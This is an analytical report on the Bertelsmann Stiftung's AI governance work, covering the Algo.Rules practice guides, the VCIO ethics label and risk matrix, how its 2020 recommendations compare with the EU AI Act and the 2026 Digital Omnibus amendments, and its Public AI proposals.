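The nine Algo.Rules are too short to explain how programmers should apply them in their daily work, so the project also published guides. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules*, written by Michael Puntschuh and Lajla Fetic for developers and their managers, appeared in June 2020. It cites a British survey in which about 60 percent of AI developers doubted whether their products were harmless, and 78 percent wanted practical help in thinking about the effects of their work.

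Developers start by estimating how much a system matters, based on how much harm it could do, to how many people, and how much those people depend on it. They also consider whether people can avoid the decision without suffering for it and whether someone can reverse it. An automatic cooling system needs less scrutiny than software that diagnoses diseases.

Each rule comes with a checklist. Under rule 3, developers consider whether software is the right way to reach the goal and which results they want to avoid. Under rule 7, they decide who could order a shutdown and what would replace the system. Puntschuh and Fetic also argue that following such rules is good for business, because customers and skilled staff prefer companies that do. This is probably not true in general, since companies would then need little persuading.

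The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung*, a guide for public administration, followed later in 2020. It describes eleven roles and divides a project into three phases:

- In planning, decision-makers, planners and coordinators define the problem, estimate the effects and consult the people concerned. They also set "red lines" that the system must not cross.
- In development, funding agencies, developers and technical staff turn ethical aims into firm requirements and prepare the authority for the change.
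- In use, the roles are the offices that deploy the system, its users, the people it affects, outside supporters and independent evaluators. The tasks include training, complaints, audits and repairs.

The guide's sample requirements for public tenders are probably its most useful part. An authority can prescribe a goal, such as users knowing why the system produced a result, or the means, such as giving a simple explanation of the main factors with every result. Prescribing the means is more binding but may rule out a better solution that a developer would have found.

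The guide illustrates its advice with three real systems: an Austrian program for assessing jobseekers, crime forecasting in North Rhine-Westphalia, and Bobbi, a chatbot that answers questions about Berlin's public services. All three were under way years before the guide came out, so they aren't evidence that anyone used it. The foundation says that almost 500 people helped develop the Algo.Rules, but that figure doesn't measure how many organisations follow them.

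The Austrian program also shows how little good procedure can resolve. It estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from data such as sex, age, citizenship and caring duties, and sorted them into three groups, of which the middle one was to get the most support. The program could have affected about 1.2 million people a year. The employment service had required its contractor to disclose the calculation method, and advisers could correct wrong data. Critics still objected, and in August 2020 Austria's data protection authority prohibited the program, which led to a long court dispute. Much of the criticism was about whether the state should spend less on people with poor prospects, a question that can't be resolved through documentation.

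### A label with several grades

In April 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group published *From Principles to Practice*, a proposal for measuring how far an AI system respects certain values. The engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group, which included philosophers, computer scientists and researchers who study the effects of technology.

Its VCIO model breaks values down into criteria, indicators and observables. A value such as transparency is too vague to measure, so the group divided it into criteria, such as whether outsiders can get information about the system. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions, and each question has observables, which are possible answers ranked from best to worst. An inspector can check which answer is true.

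The results appear on a label like the energy label on European refrigerators, with grades from A to G. Transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability are graded separately, so unfair treatment of people remains visible even if a system protects privacy well.

The following simplified example grades an invented hiring program on transparency.

| Criterion | Indicator | Observable | Grade |
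|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Does the provider record where the data came from? | Yes, completely | A |
| Data | Can people see which data the program uses, and for what? | In general, but not for a single application | C |
| Access | Who can understand the explanations? | Recruiters, but not applicants | E |
| Access | Who can get information about the data and the model? | Nobody outside the company | G |

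If A counts as 1 and G as 7, the average is (1 + 3 + 5 + 7) / 4 = 4, so the program gets a D. If only the weakest answer counts, it gets a G. Someone has to choose between these methods, and a company with one very weak answer will prefer the average.

Because the grades alone don't show whether a system is good enough for its purpose, the group also used a risk matrix by Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig, which underlies the test in the guide for developers as well. The matrix sorts systems into five classes by the possible harm and by how far people depend on the decision. Systems in the lowest class need no ethics rating. The requirements then rise with each class until the highest, where nobody should use AI at all.

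A hiring program can change class without any change to its code, depending on how many employers use it. A rejected applicant can try elsewhere when only one small firm uses the program, but when most employers in an industry use it, the applicant gets the same low score at each of them, so the program needs better grades.

### What became of the label

VDE developed the model further with companies including Bosch and Siemens, and published VDE SPEC 90012 in 2022. This is a technical specification, which a group of interested organisations can agree on faster than a full standard. It describes how to grade a system but sets no minimum grades, so a seller can advertise a system graded F. Buyers can set their own minimums, such as a B for privacy.

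MISSION KI, a programme funded by the German government, published a voluntary quality standard in 2025 that uses the same steps from values to observables. The standard is mainly for systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, for which the law requires little.

The link to European standards is looser. Sebastian Hallensleben of VDE, who coordinated the AI Ethics Impact Group, went on to chair the committee in which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC prepare technical standards for the AI Act. His role gave the group's ideas a way into the committee, but it doesn't show that the committee adopted them. The method has clearly lasted beyond the project, though mostly in non-binding documents.

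### Do voluntary rules work?

Rohde's complaint about the earlier principles also applies to the Algo.Rules, because a company can ignore them without penalty. There is also some evidence that reading a code of ethics changes little. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) presented 63 students and 105 professional developers with ethical dilemmas from software work. They asked some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics, but this made no measurable difference to their decisions. However, the dilemmas were hypothetical, and reading a code once differs from working through a checklist with colleagues over months.

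Algo.Rules describes its rules as an offer and a starting point, and attributes the failure of many earlier catalogues to neglect of practical implementation. The foundation and iRights.Lab responded with the guides, but a better guide mainly helps people who already want to comply. The tender requirements are stronger because a supplier that signs a contract containing them is legally required to meet them. However, this works only where the state is the customer, which excludes most private employers and lenders.

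Some critics think that voluntary ethics can do harm. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped to write the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, accused industry in 2019 of "ethics washing", meaning that it cultivates ethical debate to delay binding laws. A label could serve this purpose well, especially if companies grade themselves. The VCIO model offers some protection, because a claim such as "we record where all our data came from" is easier to disprove than "we value transparency". But someone still needs access to check the claim, and without independent inspectors of the kind Zweig proposed in 2016, an A rating reflects only the company's own assessment.

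The objection that grading involves value judgements is harder to answer, since people have to choose the values, the questions and the weight of each answer. The AI Ethics Impact Group accepted this and tried to limit the label to describing a system, leaving politicians, buyers and the public to decide what they would tolerate. This is convincing for a question such as whether a company keeps records of its data. It is much less convincing for justice, because fairness has no agreed unit like the kilowatt-hours used to grade a refrigerator. In the dispute over COMPAS, the American program for predicting reoffending, each side measured fairness differently. A program could earn an A by one side's standard and an E by the other's, so the grade on the label would depend on who wrote the indicator.

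## What does it ask of lawmakers on AI, and have they listened?

Companies could ignore the project's rules and label, so the team also asked for binding law. In February 2020 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published a White Paper on AI and invited comments. The project replied in June with twelve recommendations in *The Urgent Need for Robust Trust* (2020). The Commission received more than 1,200 responses in all. It proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the act became law in 2024.

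The table compares the main requests with that law.

| What the foundation asked for in 2020 | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Cover simple rule-based systems as well as machine learning | Leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people |
| Sort uses into four or five risk classes and ban the worst | Has four risk levels and bans certain practices, but defines high risk mainly through lists of uses and products |
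| Close the gap in data protection law for software that only supports a human decision | Covers many such systems if they materially influence the decision |
| Require impact assessments for risky uses | Requires them from public bodies and some companies, such as banks that score customers |
| Give people an explanation of decisions about them | Gives a right to an explanation for many high-risk uses |
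| Make the supplier, not the person affected, carry the burden of proof | Contains no such rule |
| Introduce a graded ethics label | Uses the CE mark, which has no grades |
| Make suppliers to the state waive trade secrecy where it blocks an audit | Contains no general waiver |

The first row matters most for the project's own cases. APB, the French university admissions program, sorted applicants by rules officials had written, so it would probably fall outside the AI Act. The foundation had warned about excluding such systems, arguing that a simple program can change people's lives while a sophisticated one on a production line may affect nobody.

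The law came closer to what the foundation wanted on risk levels. The White Paper essentially divided AI into high-risk uses and everything else. The foundation preferred Krafft and Zweig's risk matrix because it feared that a list of risky sectors would miss dangerous uses elsewhere. The law has more levels, as the foundation wanted, but still relies on lists. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and some predictions that a person will commit a crime.

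A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof for people harmed by AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. A rejected job applicant who suspects that a program discriminated against them therefore still has to find the first evidence, although the right to an explanation may help.

### A register of the state's algorithms

The tenth recommendation was a public register of software that authorities use and that could significantly affect society. Each entry would name the provider, the system's goals and the results of its impact assessment. For instance, parents who didn't get a daycare place could find out whether a program had ranked their application and what the town wanted it to achieve. The foundation also recommended new procurement rules, because authorities can't publish this information if their suppliers keep it secret.

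The AI Act creates part of such a register. Public authorities must enter their high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the impact assessment. Entries on policing and migration go into a section the public cannot see. The duty will have little effect before December 2027, when the rules for these systems start to apply, and it doesn't cover simple rule-based programs.

The project has also called for a register in Germany. The federal government runs an online directory, the *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), where federal authorities present their AI systems, partly so that others can reuse them. This partly fulfils the foundation's idea. But states and municipalities run most German schools, police forces and social services, so a register of federal systems leaves out many of the decisions that affect people most. The Netherlands has had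 a public register since 2022 that includes local authorities and simple algorithms.

### Where the AI Act overlaps with other laws

Once the AI Act was in force, the foundation turned to the problems of complying with it. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), wrote a study for it on tensions between the AI Act and existing laws, including digital laws such as the GDPR and industry-specific ones. A white paper and a longer study in 2025 then looked for remedies. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the main obstacle was poor coordination with other laws, not the AI Act itself.

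The longer study, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, all held in September and October 2025. Most interviewees supported the law's aims. Companies complained most about having to prove the same thing twice.

The online bank N26 estimated that the AI Act's conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a system meets the law, overlapped by about 90 percent with a German rule on banks' risk management. The AI Act lets banks use their existing controls to meet most of its quality management requirements. Hacker and his co-authors found no comparable arrangement for most other duties.

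Makers of medical software already have to pass a clinical evaluation. Device law requires clinical evidence before the CE mark, but some interviewees thought the AI Act seemed to imply the reverse order. The study also criticises the AI Act's demand for "accuracy". If one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate but finds no one who is ill.

A new EU regulation on machinery already covers the safety of autonomous machines. Manufacturers of these machines would have had to follow two sets of technical requirements without knowing which took precedence. BMW similarly asked whether a brake assistant becomes any safer when a second law regulates it.

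Hacker and colleagues propose, among other things, that lawmakers should:

- take products such as machines and medical devices out of the AI Act's direct scope and write its principles into the law for each product, with the AI Act applying again if a sector misses a deadline of August 2028
- regulate AI at work through a separate directive, on which employers and unions would be consulted
- remove credit scoring and insurance from the high-risk list and add missing safeguards, such as human oversight, to financial law
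- let developers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to test any AI system for bias, and not only high-risk ones
- restrict police use of facial recognition on recorded footage as tightly as live use.

The last proposal would make the law stricter. At present, police could film a demonstration and identify the participants days later under looser rules than those for live identification.

The proposal on credit scoring is harder to reconcile with the project's earlier work. In 2020 the foundation named credit agencies as an example of where software needed more scrutiny. Banking supervision exists mainly to keep banks solvent, and a model can predict defaults well and still treat some customers unfairly. The German banking rule also doesn't directly bind a credit bureau such as Schufa, which is not a bank. The proposal could work if lawmakers added equivalent protections first. But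 the automatic return to the AI Act is meant for products, so it wouldn't protect people with bad scores if the new financial rules came late.

### Who took part in the study

The foundation paid for the study, and the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband), which represents more than 590 AI companies, supported it. Hacker and Jana Costas, who was responsible for the interviews, are professors at Viadrina. The KI Bundesverband's *Veröffentlichung der Studie “Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025) states that Robert Kilian sits on the association's board. He has also headed CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. His interests may therefore conflict, since the association's members want lighter duties while a testing company can profit from strict ones.

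The researchers chose interviewees to get a range of views. In the preface, the foundation thanks the association for "opening its networks", but the researchers don't report how many participants came through them. Most of the people quoted work for companies or represent them. The civil society groups quoted by name are the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which brings civil rights cases to court, and the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie.

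Fifteen interviews can uncover problems but can't show how common they are. The 90 percent overlap is one bank's estimate. The three authors also note that their proposals draw on their professional judgement and may go beyond the interviews. The subtitle, "An Evidence-based Study", therefore describes the account of companies' difficulties better than the proposed remedies.

### Simplification or deregulation?

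Asena Soydaş, who managed the study for the foundation, insists that simplification must not weaken protection. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte told the researchers that "simplification" was often a cover for dismantling rules. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie accused large technology companies of delaying the process and then citing the delay as a reason to postpone the law. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and unions called on the Commission to stop the Digital Omnibus, its plan to simplify the AI Act and other digital laws.

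Much of this dispute is about trust in future lawmaking. Nobody loses protection when a duty moves from the AI Act to another law if the second law is equally strict and arrives on time. Civil society groups doubt that both conditions will be met, because reopening a law gives lobbyists another chance to weaken it. Companies reply that duplicate paperwork protects nobody and burdens small firms most. Both points are reasonable, so the order of the steps matters a lot. Lawmakers could put the replacement in force before they remove the old duty.

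With the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers began by postponing parts of the AI Act. The omnibus's AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives late technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk systems only in October 2026. The delay may be practical, but rejected applicants have to wait another 16 months for the new protections.

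Lawmakers did for machinery what Hacker, Kilian and Costas had suggested for products in general. The AI requirements for machines will now come through the machinery regulation, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* cites possible overlaps as the reason. An earlier negotiating position, recorded in AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, would have ended the AI Act's direct application to all such products, not just machinery, but the final law didn't go that far. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission has until August 2027 to set out where other requirements can be limited.

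Hiring and credit scoring remain on the high-risk list, and the amended law adds a ban on apps that create fake nude images of people. The amendments neither broadly dismantle the AI Act nor adopt the reform that the study proposed. Even critics of heavy regulation were dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real".

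### Public AI

Rules can limit what companies do with AI, but they don't give Europe its own model, so in May 2025 the foundation published a white paper on Public AI, meaning AI built and governed as public infrastructure. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's announcement, *Public AI as a democratic alternative to the concentration of private power* (2025), argues that a few companies control the leading models and the computing power, data and cloud services behind them.

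The white paper's "Gradient of Publicness" treats public and private AI as the ends of a scale. A project is more public the more openly people can use it, the more it serves public goals and the more control the public has over it. A model that a company offers for free download is open to everyone, for example, but the company still decides what to build next and can stop releasing new versions. A model that a public body finances, governs and publishes under an open licence would be near the public end. The scale helps distinguish "open" from "public", which are easy to confuse, though people can still disagree about what counts as a public goal.

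In another 2025 study, the foundation examined the risks that foundation models, the large models on which many other products depend, pose to the common good. If hundreds of authorities use the same model, a fault or a price rise can affect all of them.

In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) turned the idea into recommendations for the EU. They want the EU to fund a family of European models that remain open source and under democratic control, along with the software, shared datasets and computing power the models need. They also recommend that public bodies create demand by buying AI for documented needs, and sometimes conclude that AI is the wrong tool.

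In their proposal on data, Tarkowski and Sieker want the EU to confirm that existing copyright exceptions allow developers to train AI on lawfully accessible material. Bertelsmann, the media group in which the foundation holds a large stake, lobbies for the protection of intellectual property. The proposal is therefore some evidence that the foundation's staff can publish positions that don't suit the company.

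Computing power is the most expensive part. The EU plans up to five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 advanced processors each. In *Built for Purpose?* (2025), a paper by the foundation and the Berlin think tank interface, Julia Hess and Felix Sieker asked who would use them. American data centres can rely on a few AI companies that constantly train huge models. Europe has only one comparable company, Mistral, so a gigafactory built for such customers could stand partly idle. Tarkowski and Sieker therefore recommend serving many smaller users, including start-ups, universities and public authorities, and offering them storage and technical help as well as processors.

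### Can Europe afford it?

The EU has set aside €20 billion for the gigafactories, which should cover about a third of the construction cost, implying a total of around €60 billion. Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, and OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion infrastructure plan in early 2025. OpenEuroLLM, a European project to build open language models, received nearly €40 million.

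With such a gap, a public model could be out of date by the time it is released, and authorities that had to use it would get worse service for their money. Publishing it openly would also let American and Chinese competitors use its strengths. Tarkowski and Sieker concede that money spent on AI can't be spent elsewhere and that Europe may not be able to match the strongest commercial models. They suggest sharing the cost with countries such as Canada, Brazil and India. They also point out that developers can build capable models cheaply through distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. But someone has to pay for the larger model first, so distillation does more to reduce costs than to reduce dependence on the larger model's developer.

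The brief is also unclear about how good the public models have to be. It calls for models at or near the frontier, yet it also argues that many public services don't need extreme computing power. The second claim is easier to defend. A town that wants to summarise letters or translate forms can use a modest model and benefits from running it on its own computers. For research or cyber defence, a weaker model could be a serious handicap, especially as the leading models improve.

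In the foundation's autumn 2026 survey, 67 percent of EU respondents preferred European tools, but only if the quality was comparable. This is a good argument for building competitive alternatives, but it doesn't show that people would accept worse tools or pay higher taxes for the sake of independence.

### Access, citation and adoption

The foundation has access to lawmakers. It answered the Commission's consultation, and in 2026 it took its work to an event in the European Parliament. Several of its authors also sat on official bodies. Katharina Zweig was an expert member of the Study Commission on AI (*Enquete-Kommission*), which the Bundestag set up in June 2018 to develop recommendations for lawmakers, according to its *Executive Summary of the Final Report of the Study Commission*. Mario Martini, who wrote the foundation's legal review *Automatisch erlaubt?*, belonged to the federal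 government's Data Ethics Commission.

A handout by Zweig for the Study Commission also cites one of the foundation's studies. This shows that the work reached the commission. But Zweig had written for the foundation, so the citation is little evidence of whether the politicians there found the study convincing.

It is much harder to establish whether lawmakers adopted the foundation's advice, because similar ideas often have a common source. In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission proposed five risk levels for algorithmic systems, much like the matrix that the foundation recommended to Brussels in 2020. Krafft and Zweig had already presented their matrix in early 2019, in a study for Germany's federation of consumer organisations. The foundation's version appeared only in April 2020, so it can't have been the Data Ethics Commission's source. The German government also urged the European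 Commission to use more than two risk levels. The AI Act's four levels are therefore consistent with the foundation's advice, but they don't show that lawmakers followed it.

The foundation's influence on the German government's AI strategy of 2018, updated in 2020, is also hard to trace. The strategy shares broad aims with the foundation, such as using AI for the common good, but many other organisations had the same aims, and no known document traces any of the strategy's measures to the foundation. Several foundations pay civil society groups to work on AI policy through the European AI Fund. This is meant to help those groups gain access to policymakers, and does not show that lawmakers adopted any of the Bertelsmann Stiftung's proposals.

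Hacker, Kilian and Costas have a stronger claim to the change for machinery, which came eight months after they proposed it, but their influence is still unclear. The German engineering industry, which has far more economic weight, had also been demanding the change, and any supporter could have given the reason stated in the law.

EuroStack has the strongest claim to adoption because the 2025 German coalition agreement took it up. The foundation shares the credit with the researchers, companies and politicians who also campaigned for the plan, and a coalition agreement sets out what a government intends to do but does not itself set a budget or make law.
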